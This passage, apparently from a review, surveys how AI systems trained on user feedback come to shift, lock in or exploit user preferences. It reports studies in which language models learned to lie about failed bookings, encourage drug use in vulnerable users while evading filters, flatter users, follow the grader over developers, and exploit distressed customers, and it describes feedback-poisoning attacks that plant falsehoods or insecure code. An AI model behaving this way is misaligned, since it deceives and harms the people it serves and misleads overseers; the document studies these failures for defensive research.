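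Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples is a stronger objection to using the sum. Before being influenced, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, the same person scores them at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction both times, but the sum favours influence over any horizon of two or more steps because the influenced person scores both options higher.

Carroll and colleagues test whether natural Bob's preferences should always take priority by using the same ratings and transitions in a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would welcome once she felt energetic. Many people who object to influencing Bob would approve of nudging Diana, yet any formula that uses only the ratings and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

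This argument depends on the model leaving out morally relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that a richer model could include such facts, but doubt that developers could collect all of them in practice.

### How far ahead the system plans

Bob's case illustrates a more general result. Carroll and colleagues consider a finite process without randomness and with two states of mind. The user starts in $\theta_0$, and an influence action moves them permanently to $\theta_1$. Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average rating per step in the long run, with each rating given at the time. Their Theorem 1 applies if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

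$$\bar r(\pi,s_1,\theta_1)-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_0)>\epsilon$$

for a positive $\epsilon$, where $s_1$ is the state just after the influence action and $\Pi_0$ contains the policies that never change the user. The sum of real-time ratings then creates an incentive to influence once the horizon is long enough. In other words, if the changed user would eventually give better average ratings than the unchanged user ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing the user. The reason is that reaching $\theta_1$ has a fixed cost, while the benefit keeps growing with every later step.

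A shorter planning horizon removes some of the system's incentives to influence users' preferences. The system can't learn a form of influence that takes more steps than it plans for, and it won't choose one whose reward would come after the horizon ends. But a system with a short horizon also doesn't account for the harm its influence causes later.

Suppose an accurate headline earns 2 points from a trusting reader and clickbait earns 3, but the item after clickbait earns nothing because the reader feels cheated. A system that considers only the next item always chooses clickbait. A system that plans two items ahead starts with the accurate headline, because following it with clickbait earns 5 points in total, while starting with clickbait earns 3. If it makes a new two-item plan before each item, it chooses the accurate headline every time and never shows clickbait. If the session ends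 after two items, it shows clickbait second.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to addict its users. But the incentive to influence users doesn't always grow with the horizon. In one example they constructed, influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but not optimal from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and no longer optimal from 16.

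It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender may pick each video separately but rank the candidates by predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Each retraining estimates how much watch time follows a recommendation under the current recommender, and the new version picks the videos with the highest estimates. Alternating these two steps is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. If the estimates are accurate and the environment is stable, it converges on the policy that maximises watch time over the session. Similarly, if Marta's provider ranks baskets by her predicted spending over the next year, repeated retraining can produce a year-long plan even though the software only chooses the next basket.

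### Eight objectives

If no horizon is safe, the objective itself has to account for changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. In the table, $r_t(\theta)$ is the rating that a user in state of mind $\theta$ would give to step $t$. Each formula except the last is an expected value to maximise.

| Objective | Formula | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$ | The person living through each moment judges it. | Influencing Bob pays from horizon 3. |
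| Final reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_H)$ | People often judge better in hindsight. | Influencing Bob pays even at horizon 1. |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_0)$ | Changing the user doesn't change the standard. | It can lock in old preferences or lead people into lives they dislike. |
| Natural-shift reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,r_t(\theta)$ | It allows for changes that would happen without the system. | It gives no credit for helping users improve on those changes, and some harmful influence still pays. |
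| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$, with $\theta$ evolving as under inaction | It rules out influence. | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction. |
| Myopic reward | $r_t(\theta_t)$ for the next step only | The system can't plan to exploit future preferences. | It favours clickbait and makes the system less capable. |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta^*)$ | It uses the user's best judgement, $\theta^*$. | Someone has to decide which judgement is best. |
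| ParetoUD | See below | No version of the user does worse than without the system. | Inaction is often the only policy that qualifies. |

Several of these resemble methods already in use. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward. If each token counts as a step, ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If each answer counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. Such training can lead to influence in practice as well as in theory. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) described a language model that in rare cases learned to manipulate users when trained to earn their thumbs-up.

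Initial reward can favour actions that change the user as a side effect, although it looks safest because the system gains nothing by changing the standard. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he comes to hate it and rates every further step at −10. Natural-shift reward leads to the same advice, because he would have kept this ambition without the assistant.

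ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, first requires a policy to be "unambiguously desirable". Every reachable state of mind must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other passing policy can improve on for one state of mind without doing worse for another. This avoids comparing scales, because each state of mind compares the system only with inaction.

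The rule works when a person's possible selves mostly agree. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. For Bob and Diana the rule allows only inaction, so the trainer never nudges Diana. Requiring approval from every self still has an advantage over asking people afterwards whether they are glad of a nudge. Bob would say yes once influenced, but the nudge may have produced his approval.

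### Preference lock-in

Preference lock-in means a system keeps a person in a state of mind they would otherwise have left. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences. Under initial reward, which scores the system by those preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest by chance, the system would revive his interest and ignore his new ratings.

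A system can also lock in a preference by preventing the experience that would change it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player at first likes only delivering finished dishes but comes to enjoy whatever job they do. Putting one onion in a pot would move the player's preference halfway towards onions. A robot that serves the initial preference therefore has an incentive to keep the player away from the onions, even when using them would raise the score. Similarly, an assistant that serves Marta's original taste for meat has an incentive to hide the recipe that might make her vegetarian.

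Regular retraining solves part of the problem. If the developer measured Bob's preferences before every step, the system would leave him alone once he had lost interest. But while he is influenced, he asks for more conspiracy theories, which keep him influenced until the next measurement. If the system did nothing for one step, he would return to his natural state, but the preferences measured while he is influenced never favor doing nothing. This system passes every test on current data, as did the model that settled on Marta's doubled interest in soup.

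Retraining works better when the change comes from outside the system, as when a user starts a new diet. When the system may be maintaining a preference, the developer could measure that preference again after the user takes a break from recommendations. A break may not remove the system's influence, since people who switched off X's algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had led them to.

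### Alice and the fast food

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

The argument for following Alice's earlier instruction is that she expected to make this very request and asked the assistant not to count it. If the assistant gives in the first time she asks, the instruction achieves nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often plan to pass up an earlier reward for a later one when both are distant, then switch to the earlier one as it gets close. Alice's retraction may be a predictable reversal of this kind.

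People already ask others to hold them to their plans, and the economist Thomas Schelling studied such arrangements in the 1980s. An AI system could be a more consistent enforcer than a friend, at least if Alice can't switch it off. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this work on self-control mostly deals with cases where the right course is clear, and it may not be clear in Alice's case.

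She may now know things she didn't know before. Her test results may have improved, or she may have found that a strict diet makes her miserable. She is also the one who has to live with the refusal.

Parfit's work helps to explain why neither self automatically takes priority. In Carroll and colleagues' summary of his *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the "present-aim theory" is that people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to future ones. The "self-interest theory" is that they should do what will be best for them in the long run, even against their present desires. The first theory supports Alice both when she makes the rule and when she breaks it, so an assistant can't use it to decide which Alice to obey. The second leaves open what is best for her in the long run, although it seems to favour the diet. Parfit also thought that people can't in practice judge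 a life from no particular time, because they make every judgement from some point within it.

The present self's claim is weaker if the assistant caused the change of mind. In one version of the story, training to maximise Alice's satisfaction teaches the assistant that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging healthy habits. She ends up truly satisfied, but her new attitude isn't independent support for what the assistant did.

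ParetoUD does not settle the matter either. Under this criterion, the assistant should refuse the order, but only because refusing is inaction. If Alice had instead asked the assistant to cancel any junk food she ordered herself, the criterion would rule out cancelling, because that is an action her hungry self opposes.

A better solution is for Alice to agree in advance on what will count as a change of mind. The assistant could refuse her order at first but place it if she asks again at noon the next day, since a craving will usually have passed by then, unlike a considered decision. The rule could lapse after three months unless she renews it, and end at once if her doctor lifts the diet. The assistant wouldn't argue for either side unless she asked.

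The earlier Alice still sets the rule, and she can't foresee everything. If she has diabetes and her blood sugar drops, she may need something sweet immediately, so the rule should have an exception for emergencies. Alice can also buy the burger herself. The assistant's refusal would be much harder to justify if it controlled her only way of getting food. The delay should apply only when she lifts a restriction on the assistant. If she tells it to stop ordering something, it should stop at once.

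### Standards for the role

Explicit rules like Alice's cover only the changes a user foresees. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a more general alternative to such rules, no longer treating preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and can't always weigh those values on a single scale. Preferences also depend on context and change over time. Learning a reward function therefore suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs, but not an assistant that helps with everything.

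Tan and colleagues would instead align a general assistant with "the normative ideal of a good assistant" and other systems with standards suited to their roles. They would have everyone with a stake in a system help negotiate its standards.

This removes one incentive that the eight objectives share. If the standard is whether the assistant compared prices honestly and followed Marta's instructions, the assistant can't score better by making her like soup more. A company can also publish such a standard and let others check it before anyone's preferences change.

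The proposal gives usable rules where people already agree about a role. For example, most people would accept that a financial adviser should disclose a commission even if the client is happy. The proposal is less helpful in Alice's case, because people disagree about whether a good assistant would order the fast food. Negotiation might produce a policy such as the one-day delay, but the ideal alone doesn't imply it. AI systems can also change the negotiators' views, so the same problem could arise for society as a whole. Tan and colleagues present their alternative as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

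### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran still take preferences into account but limit how a system may shape them. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They propose that the system maximise an estimate of the user's well-being over time, subject to five constraints.

| Constraint | Requirement | Problem |
|---|---|---|
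| Inner coherence | Total conflict between the layers stays below a limit. | Talking Alice out of caring about her health also reduces conflict. |
| Reflective endorsement | The user has little regret, judged by their preferences at the end. | Influenced Bob has no regrets. |
| Bounded influence | The user's preferences stay close to those under a baseline policy. | The result depends on the baseline. |
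| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow. | The facts may be uncertain. |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When the user's preferences are unclear, the system keeps their options open. | The requirement has no exact formula yet. |

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it, so it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Bounded influence allows more, since the baseline needn't be inaction. For an educational system, it could be what a human tutor would do. The constraint is

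$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all }t$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the distance at time $t$ between the user's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline.

The formula counts a lasting change again every week. Suppose Marta's taste is scored from 0 (committed meat-eater) to 1 (vegetarian), and a recipe from the assistant permanently moves her by 0.2. That gap adds 0.2 to the sum each week, so a budget of $B=5$ runs out after 25 weeks, even though she changed only once and may be glad she did. Kanwal and Tran also intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so a shift of 0.2 is treated the same whether it happens overnight or over a year. Limiting $\Delta_{t+1}-\Delta_t$ would come closer to what they want.

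Epistemic integrity is the most useful of the five. It distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, though the two have identical ratings, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any. It would also forbid the assistant from falsely reassuring Alice about her health. A provider could test it by asking users factual questions before and after months of use, at least on topics where the evidence is clear.

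Applying the other constraints requires more decisions. Kanwal and Tran leave open the limits, the baseline and the ways of measuring preferences, and say these choices are partly moral. A company that set its own limits could make them loose enough to permit almost anything. If Alice knows exactly how unhealthy the fast food is, epistemic integrity doesn't determine whether the assistant should order it, so the assistant still needs the rule she agreed to in advance.

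## Language models that learn to please or mislead users

In the thought experiment about Alice, her assistant learns that soothing her worries earns better ratings than encouraging healthy habits. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained real language models on ratings from simulated users and got assistants much like hers, as they report in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

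### What simulated users taught a model

The main experiments used four settings and started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues collected the best- and worst-rated conversations, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the cycle with each new version until ratings stopped rising.

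| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
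| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in these settings, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. KTO finds new tactics only through random variation in the model's answers. Presumably an answer slightly softer on drug use than usual got a better rating, training made such answers more common, and the next round started from there. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

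Even a sensible user could be fooled in the booking case, because the simulated traveller can't see the tool's error message. Kongsilp's airline customers also sincerely thanked an agent whose failure they couldn't see, but the booking model learned to get such thanks by lying.

Williams and colleagues also asked the trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful answer as good for the user, although training hadn't included any written reasoning. A provider that searches a model's reasoning for bad intentions might therefore find few, even when its answers are harmful.

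### Why 2% of users are enough

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for the therapy-style chats. The researchers therefore mixed two groups. "Gameable" users had a background suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else proper advice. This also happened when the gameable users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

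The size of the group matters so little because the model can treat each group separately. If a share $p$ of users is vulnerable, the average rating is

$$p\,r_v(y_v)+(1-p)\,r_o(y_o)$$

where $y_v$ and $y_o$ are the answers the model gives to vulnerable and other users, and $r_v$ and $r_o$ are the ratings those groups give. The best choice of $y_v$ doesn't depend on $p$. Suppose encouragement earns 1 from vulnerable users and −1 from the rest, and a warning earns the reverse. With $p=0.02$, warning everyone averages 0.96, while encouraging only the vulnerable averages 1. The gain is small, but nobody's feedback opposes it.

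The harm is then hard to see in averages. If 2% of conversations are with vulnerable users, and the model encourages drug use in 90% of those and in none of the others, the overall rate is 1.8%. The average rating goes up, so an A/B test would favour the new model. Standard tests can also miss the behaviour, because their questions may contain none of the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy) and for toxic language. Even models trained with only gameable users often scored about the same as before training. With 2% gameable users, there was no difference. To detect the harm, a provider would have to test the model with users who seem vulnerable and report those results separately.

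### Two defences that partly failed

The first defence was to mix safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-style chats. But they improved the model's benchmark scores, so this defence could make a harmful model look safer.

The second used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, so that the model wouldn't learn from them. The researchers tried having it judge conversations by a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm score. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

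In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking about the weather in New York. The judge often missed this. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Filtering changes which tactics training rewards, but training still rewards tactics that please the user and get past the judge.

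These results show what such training can do, but not how often it would do so with real people, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. Still, it is plausible that some people reward manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven situations. Participants often mistook flattery for ordinary politeness. Most resisted the manipulation they noticed, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when it felt comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample is too small to show how common such people are in the population.

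### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta has tried this kind of training on its chatbot, whose users can add a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

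The replies also became more "bubbly". When training weighted hearts too heavily, the model started closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, so such closings were an easy way to earn one. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on them. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

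Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in Han and colleagues' results, although they write in their introduction that the gains came while maintaining both. Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose, so they preferred the smaller weight.

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The test therefore gives little information about how people felt about the replies that got no heart, which are nearly all of them.

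### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

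The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

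OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, gave a simpler explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The later account is more plausible because it explains why tests of the separate changes did not reveal the problem. But it is only an early assessment, and neither post compares versions trained with and without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

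Four kinds of checks failed to stop the release:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy.
- In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

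OpenAI relied on the good figures despite the testers' unease. But its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn good ratings. The tests were therefore partly measuring the same thing as the reward, so good results were weak evidence that the model had improved.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A saved checkpoint limited the damage, but hundreds of millions of people could have used the faulty model in the meantime.

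OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In its earlier post, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but a longer horizon can also reward a model for changing what satisfies them, as in Bob's case.

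Training on preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models whose developers had published a checkpoint after each stage of training. On three benchmarks, models that had only learned to imitate example answers already reached at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a further stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

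None of these models learned repeatedly from its own users' ratings, so the study doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation. But it suggests that dropping the thumbs reward wouldn't remove sycophancy, and that live training usually starts with a model that already flatters people, which gives users flattering answers to reward.

### How the goblins spread

A reward sometimes changes behaviour in contexts where nobody applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and rose further with GPT-5.4.

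"Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets in an audit, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

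OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but creature words became more common without those instructions too, by nearly the same proportion. The company then reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which could reinforce the habit. In March 2026, it retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so it had the habit too, although OpenAI never offered it with that personality. For its coding product, the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

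In Williams and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model behaved harmfully only with the vulnerable users. One likely reason is that the other users marked harmful answers down, which taught the model to distinguish the groups. OpenAI's training probably didn't penalise mentioning goblins in ordinary answers. So if some of Marta's fellow customers reward jokes about vegetables, a shared update could spread the jokes to every customer until enough of them object.

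### Pleasing the grader

In all these cases, a grader scores the model's answers during training. The model may learn to do what the grader is supposed to measure, such as serving the user well, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave the same as long as the grader is accurate.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the two preferences are swapped. Both copies then face a coding task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish only by breaking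 the promise. If $R$ is the rate of broken promises, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader: finish, leadership: honesty})-R(\text{grader: honesty, leadership: finish})$$

A model that follows its developer's preference should score below zero, and one that follows the grader's should score above zero. The documents have to describe both preferences, because a model given only the grader's may treat it as the developer's too.

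The researchers tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that built up its abilities through reinforcement learning, without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So more reinforcement learning was associated with much greater sensitivity to the grader. The pattern also appeared for harmless choices of coding style when averaged over 14 tests, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests. Training a model to hack its rewards strengthened the effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points.

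OpenAI never released these o3 checkpoints, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. In a system that learns from its users, the grader is often the software that interprets their reactions. A model that has learned to get high scores from that software would serve Marta well only when the software interprets her reactions correctly. It might also behave well in a test because it predicts that the test will reward good behaviour.

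### What tests of released models show

Simulations can show that a kind of training produces manipulation, and company disclosures can show that milder manipulation has occurred in real products. Neither shows how common the problem is, because researchers choose how simulated users respond, and companies report only what they notice and decide to publish. Tests of released models give a better idea of how common it is, though they usually can't show what caused the behaviour.

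Sycophancy remains widespread by at least one measure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the considerations for and against the user's position in the first responses of 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models as of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, and there was no trend over time. The improvements OpenAI promised in 2025 have not led to a visible decline in sycophancy across the industry on this measure.

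*Pander Score* (2026) reports larger differences. It measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim moves towards the view implied in the user's prompt. In conversation, the scores of leading models ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the prompt gave an instruction instead, all 18 models tested were much more likely to go along with claims they would otherwise dispute.

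The two results are compatible, because a model can keep its answer about whether a claim is true and still list mostly reasons in favour of a user's plan. Supporting a user isn't always wrong, so it helps to compare models with people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. The exact scores deserve caution. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's view as a question rather than a statement changes the results substantially, and concerns that researchers often use automatic judges without checking them against human opinion.

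Released models can also exploit vulnerable people when a company tells them what to sell. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. With the instruction, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

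Jiang and colleagues tested whether models target vulnerable people by comparing replies to customers who mentioned a difficulty and replies to customers who said the opposite. Suppose the instruction raises the share of replies that use the customer's situation to pressure them from 2% to 20% among people short of money, and from 1% to 9% among people with plenty. The increases are 18 and 8 percentage points, so the targeting effect is 10 points. In the nine open models, the measured effect was 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress.

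Fourteen models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so this behaviour isn't inevitable in a capable model. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the goal fairly often but put less pressure on customers who were short of money, and it advised one of them not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

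The manipulation in these tests comes from a company's instruction, so the results show that most of the models can already recognise and exploit a vulnerability, but not that any of them learned to do so from user feedback. If Marta's provider rewarded its assistant for completed sales, training could reinforce that ability without such an instruction.

User ratings might not reveal that a model is misleading people. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Automatic judges may not help much either. Without special training, they averaged at most 62% accuracy at telling exploitative sales talk from other sales talk, compared with 79% for detectors trained for this task.

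But the conversations were artificial and only one reply long, and no real customer had to decide anything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in Britain, India and the United States that measured how often a model's replies were manipulative separately from how well the manipulation worked. According to Jiang and colleagues, how often it occurred didn't reliably predict how well it worked, so the share of manipulative replies isn't an estimate of how many people those replies would mislead.

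### When someone else pays

An assistant can also serve its user faithfully at another person's expense. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains an agent on the replies it gets in ordinary use. One simulated user is a student who has the agent do maths homework and doesn't want it to look AI-written. The student asks for revisions whenever an answer contains signs of AI such as bold text, numbered lists or a box around the result. The agent learns from these requests to leave the signs out from the start.

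A simulated teaching assistant, who wants detailed grading, and a simulated teacher, who wants friendly comments, also use an agent. When one model learned from both of them and the student, it satisfied the student after an average of 11.6 sessions, compared with 19.2 when it learned from the student alone. The same model was therefore learning to give all three users what they asked for, by grading the homework thoroughly, praising it warmly and hiding from the teacher who did it.

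*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says this is arguably an example of a continual learner in an environment with poor incentives. Before release, a developer can leave out training tasks that reward dishonesty, but a system that keeps learning after release gets its tasks from users, some of whom want help deceiving others. Marta might be delighted if her assistant got her a refund by falsely claiming that a kettle had arrived broken, but the shop would lose the money.

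Better estimates of the user's preferences can't solve this problem, because the student's preference is stable, the agent has permission to act, and the feedback is honest. All eight objectives for handling changing preferences would also leave the teacher out, because they score the agent only by its user's judgements. The standards Tan and colleagues propose for the agent's role could include the teacher, since everyone with a stake would help negotiate them.

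Freezing the weights wouldn't prevent the deception either. An agent that stored what it learned with Mem0, a memory system, took 13.4 sessions to satisfy the student, while an agent whose weights were trained on the student alone took 19.2. But a provider can at least read a stored note about making homework look human-written and refuse to keep it.

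## Users who deliberately give false feedback

Feedback poisoning means deliberately giving false feedback, as when the ready-meal seller uses its accounts to praise its meals whatever they taste like. This differs from the homework example, where the student's feedback was honest and the harm came from what the student wanted.

### What attackers control and whom they reach

The damage an attacker can do depends on what they control and on whether the resulting update reaches other people.

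| What the attacker controls | Example | Effect of a per-user update | Effect of a shared update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A seller praises its own meals. | The seller's account gets more of those meals. | Every customer may get slightly more of them. |
| Requests and ratings | A user steers a chatbot into false answers and approves them. | The user's own chatbot repeats the falsehoods. | Other people may get the same false answers. |
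| Many accounts | One person does either of these several hundred times. | Only the fake accounts change. | The effect grows with the number of accounts. |
| The text of training data | Someone publishes documents for a developer to collect. | Usually none. | The model may learn a hidden behaviour. |

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from the people it talked to, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within days, Microsoft apologised for Tay's offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). The company said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which it didn't describe. But according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), Tay produced some of the tweets by repeating users' words on request. Doing so didn't require learning, so Tay is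 weaker evidence of feedback poisoning than its reputation suggests.

Recommender systems and spam filters provide clearer cases. Sellers have long used fake profiles to push their own products up a ranking or a rival's down. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* found that one widely used kind of recommender, which suggests what people with similar ratings liked, is highly susceptible to this. Not clicking can also be false feedback. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes bots that repeatedly run searches that bring up a rival's advertisement and then don't click on it. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Google's Elie Bursztein reported that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam".

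### Teaching a model falsehoods with a thumbs-up

When a language model learns from feedback on its own answers, users can rate those answers but can't write them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this limit protects the model. The attacker, like any ordinary user, chooses the request and the rating. They look for requests that sometimes make the model produce a falsehood, and approve the falsehood when it appears.

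Hillel and colleagues simulated the resulting feedback and used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated examples. Of these, 10% were poisoned and the rest represented ordinary users' feedback. The researchers also checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of about the same size. The table shows how often the trained Zephyr model gave the attacker's answer.

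| What the attacker tried to teach | Questions with two options | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack (5% before training) | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% without poisoned data) | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

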